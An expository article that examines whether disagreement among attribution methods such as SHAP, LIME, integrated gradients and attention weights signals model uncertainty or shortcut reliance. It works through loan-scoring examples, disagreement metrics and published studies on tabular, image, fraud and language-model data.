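# Disagreement among attribution methods as a signal of model uncertainty or misalignment

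## What attribution methods compute and why their disagreement might matter

Attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Given a model and one input, such as a loan application, an image or a sentence, an attribution method scores each part of the input, or *feature*, by how much it mattered to the output. The list of scores is an *attribution*. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are among the best-known methods. Developers use them to find out which features a faulty model relies on, and lenders use them to explain rejections to applicants.

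Attribution methods often disagree about the same model and input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had often encountered it. When several methods point to different features, the model's prediction for that input may be uncertain, or the model may rely on something its developers never intended. If so, a bank or hospital could use the disagreement to flag cases for human review.

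### One loan, two sets of reasons

Take a bank whose model scores applicants for the risk of default and denies anyone above a cut-off. An invented applicant has four marks against them: a short credit history, high utilization (most of their available credit is already drawn), missed payments, and several recent credit inquiries. The short history and the high utilization add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. The missed payments add 3 and the inquiries 2.5, each regardless of the rest. If each mark counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the model is

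$$s = 4hu + 3m + 2.5r$$

and this applicant scores 9.5, against 0 for someone with a clean record. Two common methods divide up the 9.5 as follows.

| Mark against the applicant | SHAP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history (h) | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization (u) | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments (m) | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries (r) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The case and its SHAP scores come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), and the second column follows from the formula. A bank that names two reasons in its letter would cite missed payments and inquiries under SHAP but history and utilization under gradient × input, with no overlap.

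This is also a legal matter in the United States, where the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a denial. The rules don't prescribe a single way of picking those reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a SHAP-style procedure. Shanklin and colleagues point out a way this procedure could fail here. If the utilization figure were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than fixing either of the reasons SHAP puts first.

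Attribution methods also disagree on real credit data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a loan-default model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and averaged each method's scores over a sample of applicants. Owning a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh of seventeen features under SHAP. In *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), which compares methods on 9,871 home-equity credit applications, two gradient-based methods agreed with each other, but three of their top four features were not in the other methods' top four.

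One of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed described two explanations for a loan denial that conflicted much like the two columns of the table. One scored a bankruptcy as counting towards the denial, and the other scored it as counting against. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation and distrust it given the second, which treats an attribution as evidence about the model's soundness. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built an interface on a related idea. It shows two versions of SHAP beside LIME for the same model, so that experts can compare the contradictions with what they know of the field. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, concludes more narrowly that strong disagreement is a warning against trusting any single explanation without further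 checks. This is much weaker than a warning about the model. In the table's loan example, the two lists conflict even though the model is fully known and nothing about it is uncertain.

### Six ways to score a feature

Here $f(x)$ is the output to explain, a single number such as a risk score, and $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$. Most of the formulas below follow the survey in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

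The *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay put:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient depends on the units of the input. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of single dollars makes its gradient a thousand times larger. The gradient also describes the model's behavior only very close to the input.

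*Gradient × input* multiplies that rate by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the loan formula, the gradient is $4u$ for credit history and $4h$ for utilization, and both equal 4 for this applicant. This counts the joint effect twice, so the four attributions add up to 13.5, while the applicant's score is 9.5.

*Integrated gradients* avoids the double counting. It needs a second input $x'$, the *reference input*, to compare the real one with. Picture a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and let $G_i(t)$ be the gradient for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along it. The method averages this gradient over the whole line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

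$$\phi_i = \left(\int_0^1 G_i(t)\, dt\right) \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$$

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. With the clean record as the reference, utilization rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line, so the gradient for credit history rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2. Integrated gradients therefore returns 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same scores as SHAP, though the two methods can differ on other models.

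*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ records which features a copy keeps, $x_z$ is the copy, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. The user chooses how fast the weight falls off, and in the loan case this choice changes which features rank highest. Suppose LIME drops marks at random and applies no penalty. If each dropped mark halves a copy's weight, history and utilization get about 2.7 each and missed payments come first with 3. If each dropped mark cuts the weight to a tenth, history and utilization rise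 to about 3.6 and take the top two places.

*SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

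$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is the group that arrived before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. Credit history arrives before utilization in half of all orders and changes nothing, and it arrives second in the other half and adds 4, so its score is 2. The exact sum runs over every subset of features. Pratama and Tseng's model has seventeen columns and therefore 131,072 subsets, so most software approximates the sum. KernelSHAP samples subsets and runs a regression like LIME's with special weights. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

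*Attention weights* come from inside transformers, the kind of network behind language models. When a layer updates its representation of one word, it takes a weighted average of information from the other words, and the weight on word $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{n})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{n})}$$

where $q$ is a vector for the word under update, $k_i$ is a vector for word $i$, and $n$ is the length of both. The weights cost nothing extra, since the network computes them anyway. But they are all positive and sum to 1, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the output, and a large network has many sets of them. Sarpong and Commey regard attention as a partial attribution at best, citing work in which quite different attention patterns led to nearly the same prediction.

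### What it means for a feature to be absent

SHAP requires the model's output without a given feature, but most models cannot run with a feature missing. The *value function* $v(S)$ is the rule that assigns an output when only the features in $S$ are known. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common rules.

The simplest rule copies the missing values from a single reference input. A second, the interventional rule, copies them from many reference inputs and averages the outputs. Both can create unrealistic applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, for whom the model has to extrapolate. The third, the conditional rule, averages the model's output over people who share the known values, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. It considers only plausible applicants but is hard to estimate. The interventional and conditional rules are guaranteed to agree only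 when the features are independent, which they rarely are in credit data. Specialists disagree about which rule to prefer.

The choice of reference matters just as much. Suppose the bank compares the loan applicant with an approved customer who also has a short credit history but none of the other marks. Because both have the same history, its score drops to 0, and utilization gets the full 4 and becomes the first reason, even though the model and the applicant have not changed. *RbX* (2022) gives a home-equity lending example in which two references produced different SHAP scores even though the model, a small decision tree, sorted both into the same leaf and so treated them identically.

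A reference is best understood as part of the question. Asking why an applicant was denied when a typical customer was approved is different from asking why they were denied when someone just above the approval threshold was approved. Shanklin and colleagues argue that denial letters should answer the second question, since they should tell people where they fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, although its published illustration uses a customer with favorable values at the 75th percentile on every feature.

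### Two kinds of uncertainty, and stated confidence

Whether disagreement signals uncertainty depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently because one falls ill, and collecting more files would not remove this uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a model trained on only three self-employed applicants under 25 has high epistemic uncertainty about a fourth.

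The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to build many versions of the model and measure how much their outputs differ. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses the variance across such an *ensemble*. A random forest is already a collection of decision trees, so the ensemble is its 100 trees. For a neural network, the paper uses dropout sampling. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. Leaving it on at prediction time makes every run a slightly different network, and the paper compares the outputs of 50 runs.

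The same outputs yield an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. If version $j$ of $M$ gives a default probability $p_j$, and the average is $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p(1 - \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_j(1 - p_j) + \mathrm{Var}_j(p_j)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average noise that the individual versions predict, and the last term is their spread. Consider two applicants whose average default probability is 50%. For the first, every version outputs 50%, so the noise term is 0.25 and the spread is 0. For the second, half the versions output 10% and half output 90%, so the noise term is 0.09 and the spread is 0.16. A bank that sees only the average cannot tell the two apart, though more data on similar people would help only with the second. The spread is only an estimate, since versions that share their training data and design can agree about an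 applicant unlike anyone in that data.

A single model gives only one probability, its confidence in the prediction, which can be wrong. The function fitted in training also produces probabilities in regions with no training data, and many such functions become more confident the further an input is from the boundary between classes, even in those regions. *PERFEX* (2022) shows a random forest making wrong predictions with high confidence while SHAP and LIME mark one feature as clearly the more important, which makes the errors look well founded. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) points out more generally that attribution scores often don't reflect how uncertain the prediction is.

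A model's confidence can also be off across a whole population. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% chance of default do default. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, the average gap between stated and actual rates was about 12 percentage points, and their protocol allowed only 5. Yet the model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 95% of the time. An alarm only has to rank the most likely errors highest, so poor calibration alone does not prove that confidence makes a poor alarm.

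### Two senses of misalignment

In the narrow sense, a model is misaligned when it relies on reasons its makers did not intend. Often the reason is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the model was not supposed to use. For example, a loan model might rely on postcode because one poor district supplied most of the defaults in a single bad year. In the wider sense, common in writing on AI safety, a model is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Attributions are much less closely related to this wider sense, since they score the parts of an input and a goal is not part of the input. Below, "misalignment" has the narrow sense unless stated otherwise.

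A model can be misaligned without being uncertain. If a shortcut appears in thousands of training cases, the model has ample data to learn it and may use it consistently. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting disease in poultry, warns that explanation methods can agree strongly on a persistent background artifact, making it look robust.

A correct attribution can also hide an important reason for a model's output. In Pratama and Tseng's model, SHAP ranked the lender's internal loan grade second of seventeen features and a previous default sixteenth. The lender had already used credit history to set the grade, so the low rank of a previous default doesn't show that credit history had little effect on the model.

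### The argument from disagreement to unreliability

The case for treating disagreement as an alarm about the model has four premises.

1. Where training data constrain a model poorly, the function it has learned tends to be irregular around the input.
2. Irregularity makes attribution methods diverge.
3. Other causes of divergence are rare, or an investigator can hold them constant.
4. Divergence adds something to the model's own confidence.

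If the first three are true, divergence raises the probability that the model is unreliable on that input. The fourth would make that signal useful.

Mikriukov and colleagues hypothesize that high epistemic uncertainty marks regions where the boundary between classes is poorly defined and explanations are unstable, which is similar to the idea that scarce data make a function irregular. Their hypothesis concerns one method on slightly altered inputs, so it does not settle how two methods compare on the same input. Linear models are an exception to the link between scarce data and irregularity, because they keep the same slope in regions where they have no data, and they can be badly wrong there.

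For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ with an all-zeros reference, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SHAP with that single reference all return $w_i x_i$. The three can differ only if the function is nonlinear in some feature or its features interact, so disagreement among them does reflect the shape of the model. But useful models have nonlinearities and interactions for good reasons. The joint term in the loan formula is enough to make the two columns of the table differ, and it may be true that a short history is dangerous only for people who have drawn most of their credit.

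This makes the argument depend heavily on the premise about other causes. In a hypothetical case, a model is unreliable on 10% of inputs, and the methods diverge on 80% of those. If they also diverge on 10% of the reliable inputs, a divergence raises the probability of unreliability from 10% to 47%. If they diverge on 70% of the reliable inputs, it rises to only 11%.

Sarpong and Commey doubt that ordinary comparisons pass this test. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, a reference, a path and a way of altering inputs. Taken literally, this is too strict. Removing the joint term from the loan formula makes the two columns agree even though the methods still work differently, so the disagreement did depend on the model. But they are right that when methods use different settings, a disagreement can't be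 treated as evidence of a fault in the model until someone has ruled out the settings as the cause. Sharing more settings also makes two methods more alike, which leaves fewer ways for their results to differ.

Even if disagreement is a real signal, it may be redundant. If methods diverge mostly on applicants whose predicted default probability is near the cut-off, the bank can already identify those applicants from the probability alone. Disagreement would have to pick out errors among the model's confident predictions, or at least improve the ranking that confidence provides. It also takes more computation than the alternatives. The model's confidence requires no extra runs, and dropout sampling takes ten to a hundred, whereas Mikriukov and colleagues put LIME alone at 1,000 to 10,000 runs per input, and a disagreement score needs at least one more method.

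## How disagreement is measured and how common it is

Measuring disagreement requires a rule for comparing two attributions. Subtracting one method's scores from the other's does not work, because the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable.

These data scientists worked for technology and finance companies in the United States, and 22 of them almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction. They usually looked at the five to ten highest-scoring features. Twenty-one said two methods disagreed if their top features differed, 19 if a top feature counted towards the output under one method and against it under the other, and 18 if the top features were in a different order. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features they cared about, such as whether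 salary outranked credit score. The researchers built six measures of disagreement from these answers.

### Six measures on one example

Suppose two methods score five features of the same loan application.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Debt | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| Years in job | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Savings | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Age of account | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the features are ranked by the absolute value of their attributions, method A's order matches the table, and method B's is income, savings, debt, years in job, age of account. Four of the six measures use only the top $k$ features of each list. With $k = 3$, these are income, debt and years in job for A, and income, savings and debt for B.

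| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both lists contain | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain at the same rank | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both lists contain at the same rank and with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient over a chosen set of features | 0.70 |
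| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.80 |

Both top-three lists contain income and debt, so their feature agreement is two thirds. Debt has different ranks and opposite signs in the two lists, so only income meets the stricter conditions.

Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement apply to any set of features the user picks, here all five. Spearman's coefficient is

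$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The rank differences in the example are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.70$. For pairwise rank agreement, five features make ten pairs. The methods order only two of them differently, because savings overtakes both debt and years in job under method B.

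The same two attributions look fairly similar on a measure that gives 0.80 and quite different on one that gives 0.33. A loan officer would probably worry most about debt, which has opposite signs in the two lists. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement don't detect that conflict here because the features are ranked by size, ignoring sign. Ranking them from most positive to most negative would lower rank correlation to 0.30 and pairwise rank agreement to 0.60.

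The scores also depend on the number of features. If two methods ordered $d$ features at random, their feature agreement would average $k/d$, their rank agreement $1/d$, their pairwise rank agreement 0.5, and their rank correlation 0. In the example, random orders would have an average feature agreement of 0.6 for the top three, so 0.67 is barely better than chance. With 100 features, the average would be 0.03, and 0.67 would be far above chance. A bank that sets an alarm threshold for a model with seven features therefore can't reuse it unchanged for a model with a hundred.

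### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to predictions on four public datasets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Models | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | A defendant's risk label | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,482 |
| German Credit | A loan applicant's credit risk | 20 | The same four types | 200 |
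| AG News | The topic of a news sentence | Words, about 44 per sentence | LSTM | 7,600 |
| ImageNet | The object in a photograph | Pixels or image regions | ResNet-18 | 1,449 |

COMPAS is a commercial tool that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the models in this part of the study learned to predict whether it labels a defendant high or low risk. An LSTM is a neural network that reads text one word at a time. ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier, and the photographs used for explaining its predictions came from PASCAL VOC, a separate collection in which people had outlined the objects.

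The six attribution methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. These make fifteen pairs, but only LIME and KernelSHAP work on the tree-based models, which have no gradients. For the methods that rely on sampling, the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much. COMPAS has only seven features, so they could run KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets and get exact Shapley values. Random error in the methods is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

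On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. On COMPAS, this held for every measure, every $k$ and both models that have gradients. One of those models was a logistic regression, so the split does not require a complicated model. It follows from the methods' definitions, since gradient × input multiplies by the feature's value and integrated gradients multiplies by its distance from a reference, while the other two methods do neither. For the COMPAS neural network, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants.

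Feature agreement on COMPAS was relatively high, but the dataset has only seven features and the researchers had set $k$ to 5. Any two sets of five features then share at least three, so the measure could not fall below 0.60, and random orders would average 0.71. Rank agreement, which has no such minimum, fell as $k$ grew. Because it is an average over the top $k$ ranks, the methods must have matched more often at the first ranks than at later ones.

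Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, and the researchers suggest this is because its twenty features leave more room for mismatches than seven. Chance agreement rates support this explanation, since two random rankings agree on average at 14% of positions with seven features and 5% with twenty.

They also found that disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural networks than for logistic regression, and suspect that each method has more trouble describing a complex model correctly. This fits the premise that methods disagree more on irregular functions. But it doesn't help show that disagreement indicates unreliability, because the neural network and the logistic regression were equally accurate on COMPAS, at 84%. To work as an alarm, disagreement would also need to separate correct from incorrect predictions within one model, and the study does not report that comparison.

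On the news sentences, rank agreement over the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random orders of 44 words would match at about 2% of ranks, so even low agreement can be well above chance. Rank correlation was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others. The gradient-based methods correlated more with each other than they did on the tabular data, and gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top eleven words, against 25% by chance. The LSTM classified 91% of its test sentences correctly.

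On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP mostly agreed. Here the features were the outlined regions, and the two methods scored as follows.

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP on image regions |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |

The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels of the same photographs, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely an image is divided. This is plausible because most of these photographs contain only a few outlined objects, and three or four regions can be ordered in only a few ways. But the study changed both the methods and the features, so the effect of the features can't be separated from the effect of the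 methods.

Later papers tend to omit the original study's image result. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, reports that LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients frequently contradict each other across all four datasets. On photographs, the original study found no such conflict between LIME and KernelSHAP, and it compared integrated gradients only with other gradient-based methods. Sarpong and Commey summarize the findings as median rank correlations below 0.5. The original study gives no such overall figure, and a single number could not represent correlations ranging from 0.001 to 0.90.

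### How people choose between conflicting attributions

The researchers also surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry (the paper's introduction gives the total as 24). Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for the COMPAS neural network. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Participants still judged that the attributions mostly disagreed in 50% of cases, completely disagreed in 18%, and completely agreed in only 4%.

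When survey participants saw a conflict between attributions, they were asked which one they would rely on. In 38% of cases, they answered that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that included it, the highest rate of any method, and gradient × input in 7.0%, the lowest. Their reasons often had little to do with the case at hand. A third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published, and another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 32%, participants preferred the attribution that better matched their own intuition.

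Choosing the more comfortable of two attributions is risky if the purpose is to find models that predict for the wrong reasons. If a model uses race to predict risk, an accurate attribution should look wrong to a careful reader, and choosing the other one could hide the problem. One participant did notice that gradient × input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the underlying data.

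Of the 19 participants who described their daily work, 14 had encountered such conflicts in it. Seven of the 14 resolved them with personal rules, such as using a favorite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. The other two would measure how faithfully each attribution reflects the model. However, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared faithfulness measures on tabular classification problems and found that they also disagree.

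In these answers, no participant treats the conflict as a reason to doubt the prediction. But the survey was not a good test of whether participants would, because its instructions were to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk.

### Conflicting reasons for fraud alerts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied a working fraud detection system that scored payments for an online retailer. The model was a variant of a random forest with 111 features. The study explained each payment's score with LIME, the tree version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter, which follows the path through each decision tree and credits every change in the prediction to the feature at that branch. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attribution scores.

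| Pair of methods | Average overlap in the top six | Features in common |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0% | 3.2 |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0% | 2.5 |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5% | 1.4 |

These percentages are the previous study's feature agreement with $k = 6$. Two random sets of six features would overlap by about 5%, so all three pairs agree far more than they would by chance. Even so, an analyst who switched from LIME to TreeInterpreter would see four or five of the six reasons change.

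LIME's lists also varied little from one payment to the next. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features across the whole experiment, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107, and its most common feature appeared in 45.3%. Some of the disagreement between the two methods must therefore recur on almost every payment, so that part cannot help an analyst pick out the doubtful cases.

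The experiment included only payments that the model had sent for human review because their scores were near the decision threshold. It had no confident predictions to compare them with, so the overlaps cannot show whether methods disagree more when a model's predictions are uncertain.

Three professional fraud analysts then judged the payments. They saw only one explanation per payment, so they never saw two methods disagree. Their accuracy was 59.7% with SHAP, 58.6% with LIME and 56.5% with TreeInterpreter, with no statistically significant difference among the three. It was 62.0% when they saw only the payment data, without a score or explanation. Jesus and colleagues chose a sample size suited to detecting differences of about 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed smaller effects of the choice of method.

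### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers in language processing had argued about disagreement earlier, when debating whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that they do not. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) recounts that they studied text classifiers based on a bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. They compared its attention weights with gradient × input and with leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. The attention rankings correlated only weakly with those from the other two methods. Jain and Wallace also found that substantially different attention weights could produce similar predictions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026)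 treats this result as the other half of Jain and Wallace's argument.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that these findings do not rule out a role for attention in explanations. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines and tests explanation.

Both findings are compatible with that reply. A weak correlation shows that attention and gradients rank words differently, but not which ranking is wrong. If a second set of attention weights gives the same output, then the output does not determine the weights, but the model may still have relied on the ones it had.

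Several later papers nevertheless used agreement as a test, taking better correlation with an established method, such as integrated gradients, as evidence that a modified attention mechanism was more faithful. Neely and colleagues examined this practice by comparing attention with five newer methods, and those methods with each other. The five were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, and two approximations to SHAP called Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations on the real input with those on a reference input. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

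They applied these to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets. Two contained movie reviews to classify as positive or negative. The other three contained pairs of sentences or questions, and the model had to decide, for example, whether one sentence implied the other. For each dataset, they trained three copies of each model from different random starts and explained each copy's predictions on 500 test inputs.

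They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so the loan example above would score $2 \times 0.80 - 1 = 0.60$. Some of their results for the longer movie reviews (IMDb) and one set of sentence pairs (SNLI) are below.

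| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, reviews | BiLSTM, sentence pairs | DistilBERT, reviews | DistilBERT, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
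| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Attention agreed weakly with every other method on both models, and on DistilBERT almost all the other methods also agreed weakly with each other. LIME and integrated gradients ranked about 83% of word pairs in the same order when explaining the BiLSTM's predictions on reviews, but only about 55% when explaining DistilBERT's. Random ordering would give 50%. On DistilBERT, only the methods in the bottom two rows, which work in mostly the same way, were still moderately correlated. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to approximate the same values, so their near-zero correlation on DistilBERT suggests that at least one of them approximates those values poorly for that model.

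The drop in agreement from the LSTM to DistilBERT shows that disagreement depends on the model as well as the methods. Transformers like DistilBERT usually classify such texts more accurately than LSTMs do, so the drop is not a good reason to distrust DistilBERT.

### Neely's case against agreement as a test

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, mainly because those methods also correlate poorly with one another. In the full results for DistilBERT, attention correlated better than LIME did with each of the four remaining methods on three of the five datasets. On those datasets, judging methods by their correlation with others would give more reason to reject LIME than attention.

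They also argue that a low correlation can hide a similarity between methods. Their example is a film review, "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". Nearly all the methods highlight "technically", but the average Kendall's $\tau$ across methods is 0.01. This measure gives every pair of words equal weight, including pairs of unimportant words whose order is close to arbitrary.

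This only partly explains the example. The review has thirteen words and punctuation marks. If two methods agreed only on which one ranks first and ordered the other twelve at random, their $\tau$ would average about 0.15. A result of 0.01 means that the methods did not reliably rank even the same word or mark first, however similar the highlighted sentences look. The general warning still holds for long texts, where agreement on the top word hardly affects $\tau$.

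Finally, Neely and colleagues question whether a single ideal ranking exists. When two sentences contradict each other, the contradiction may depend on one word from each, with neither word obviously more important. Two attributions could then rank those words differently and both be reasonable. The joint effect of history and utilization in the earlier loan model is similar.

They recommend trying several methods and having people check which attributions match human intuition for the task. This has the weakness already seen in the survey. Shilpika and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which agrees with what people would say, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model used. If a model relies on a shortcut, the faithful attribution may be the implausible one.

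### Newer language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has carried these questions over to larger language models, though the comparisons are often indirect.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether changing attention weights changes a model's behavior. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the network converted the scores into weights. The largest constant raised attention on these tokens by 16 to 24% but had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters. Other experiments in the paper indicated that these tokens do help the models use context. They conclude that this help comes from information stored in the network's internal representations of the tokens, and that the amount of attention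 on the tokens is a poor guide to it.

This test has a gap because the researchers confirmed the rise in attention for words five positions back, but found no effect for words 40 to 90 positions back. The LLaMA result also comes from only two runs.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports a more favorable result for attention. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and earlier attempts to use attention for attribution often averaged over all of them. In one of the paper's examples, a language model answers a question about a football kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrates on the three field-goal distances in the text, while two others attend mostly to unrelated passages. Averaging would mix the useful head's weights with those of the rest.

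Their method instead learns how far to trust each head. It deletes random parts of many training texts, records how the probability of the model's response changes, and fits one coefficient per head to predict those changes. The score of a passage $i$ in a new text is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h, i}$$

where $a_{\ell h, i}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the passage, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's learned coefficient. The resulting scores were about as reliable as those of methods that repeat the deletions for every new text, and several times cheaper to compute. Attention weights can thus carry information about what a model used even when their plain average is inaccurate.

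This study also avoids much of Neely's objection, because it evaluates attributions by how the model behaves when text is deleted instead of by comparison with another method's ranking. However, this test favors attribution methods that are themselves based on deletion, and text with parts removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

LIME and integrated gradients have also been compared indirectly on newer models. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions and then write five explanations of each answer. For each explanation, they computed which words of the question mattered to the explanation and which mattered to the answer. They ranked an explanation higher the more closely the two attributions matched.

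Admoni and colleagues then compared how LIME and a version of integrated gradients ranked the five explanations on 10,880 questions. The two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures on average, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

The methods' word scores could still be related despite this result. If the five explanations of an answer were about equally good, small errors in either method would be enough to change their order. However, a further experiment also suggests that the methods disagree. The researchers trained the models to produce explanations that scored well under one method, and the gains mostly did not carry over to the other methods.

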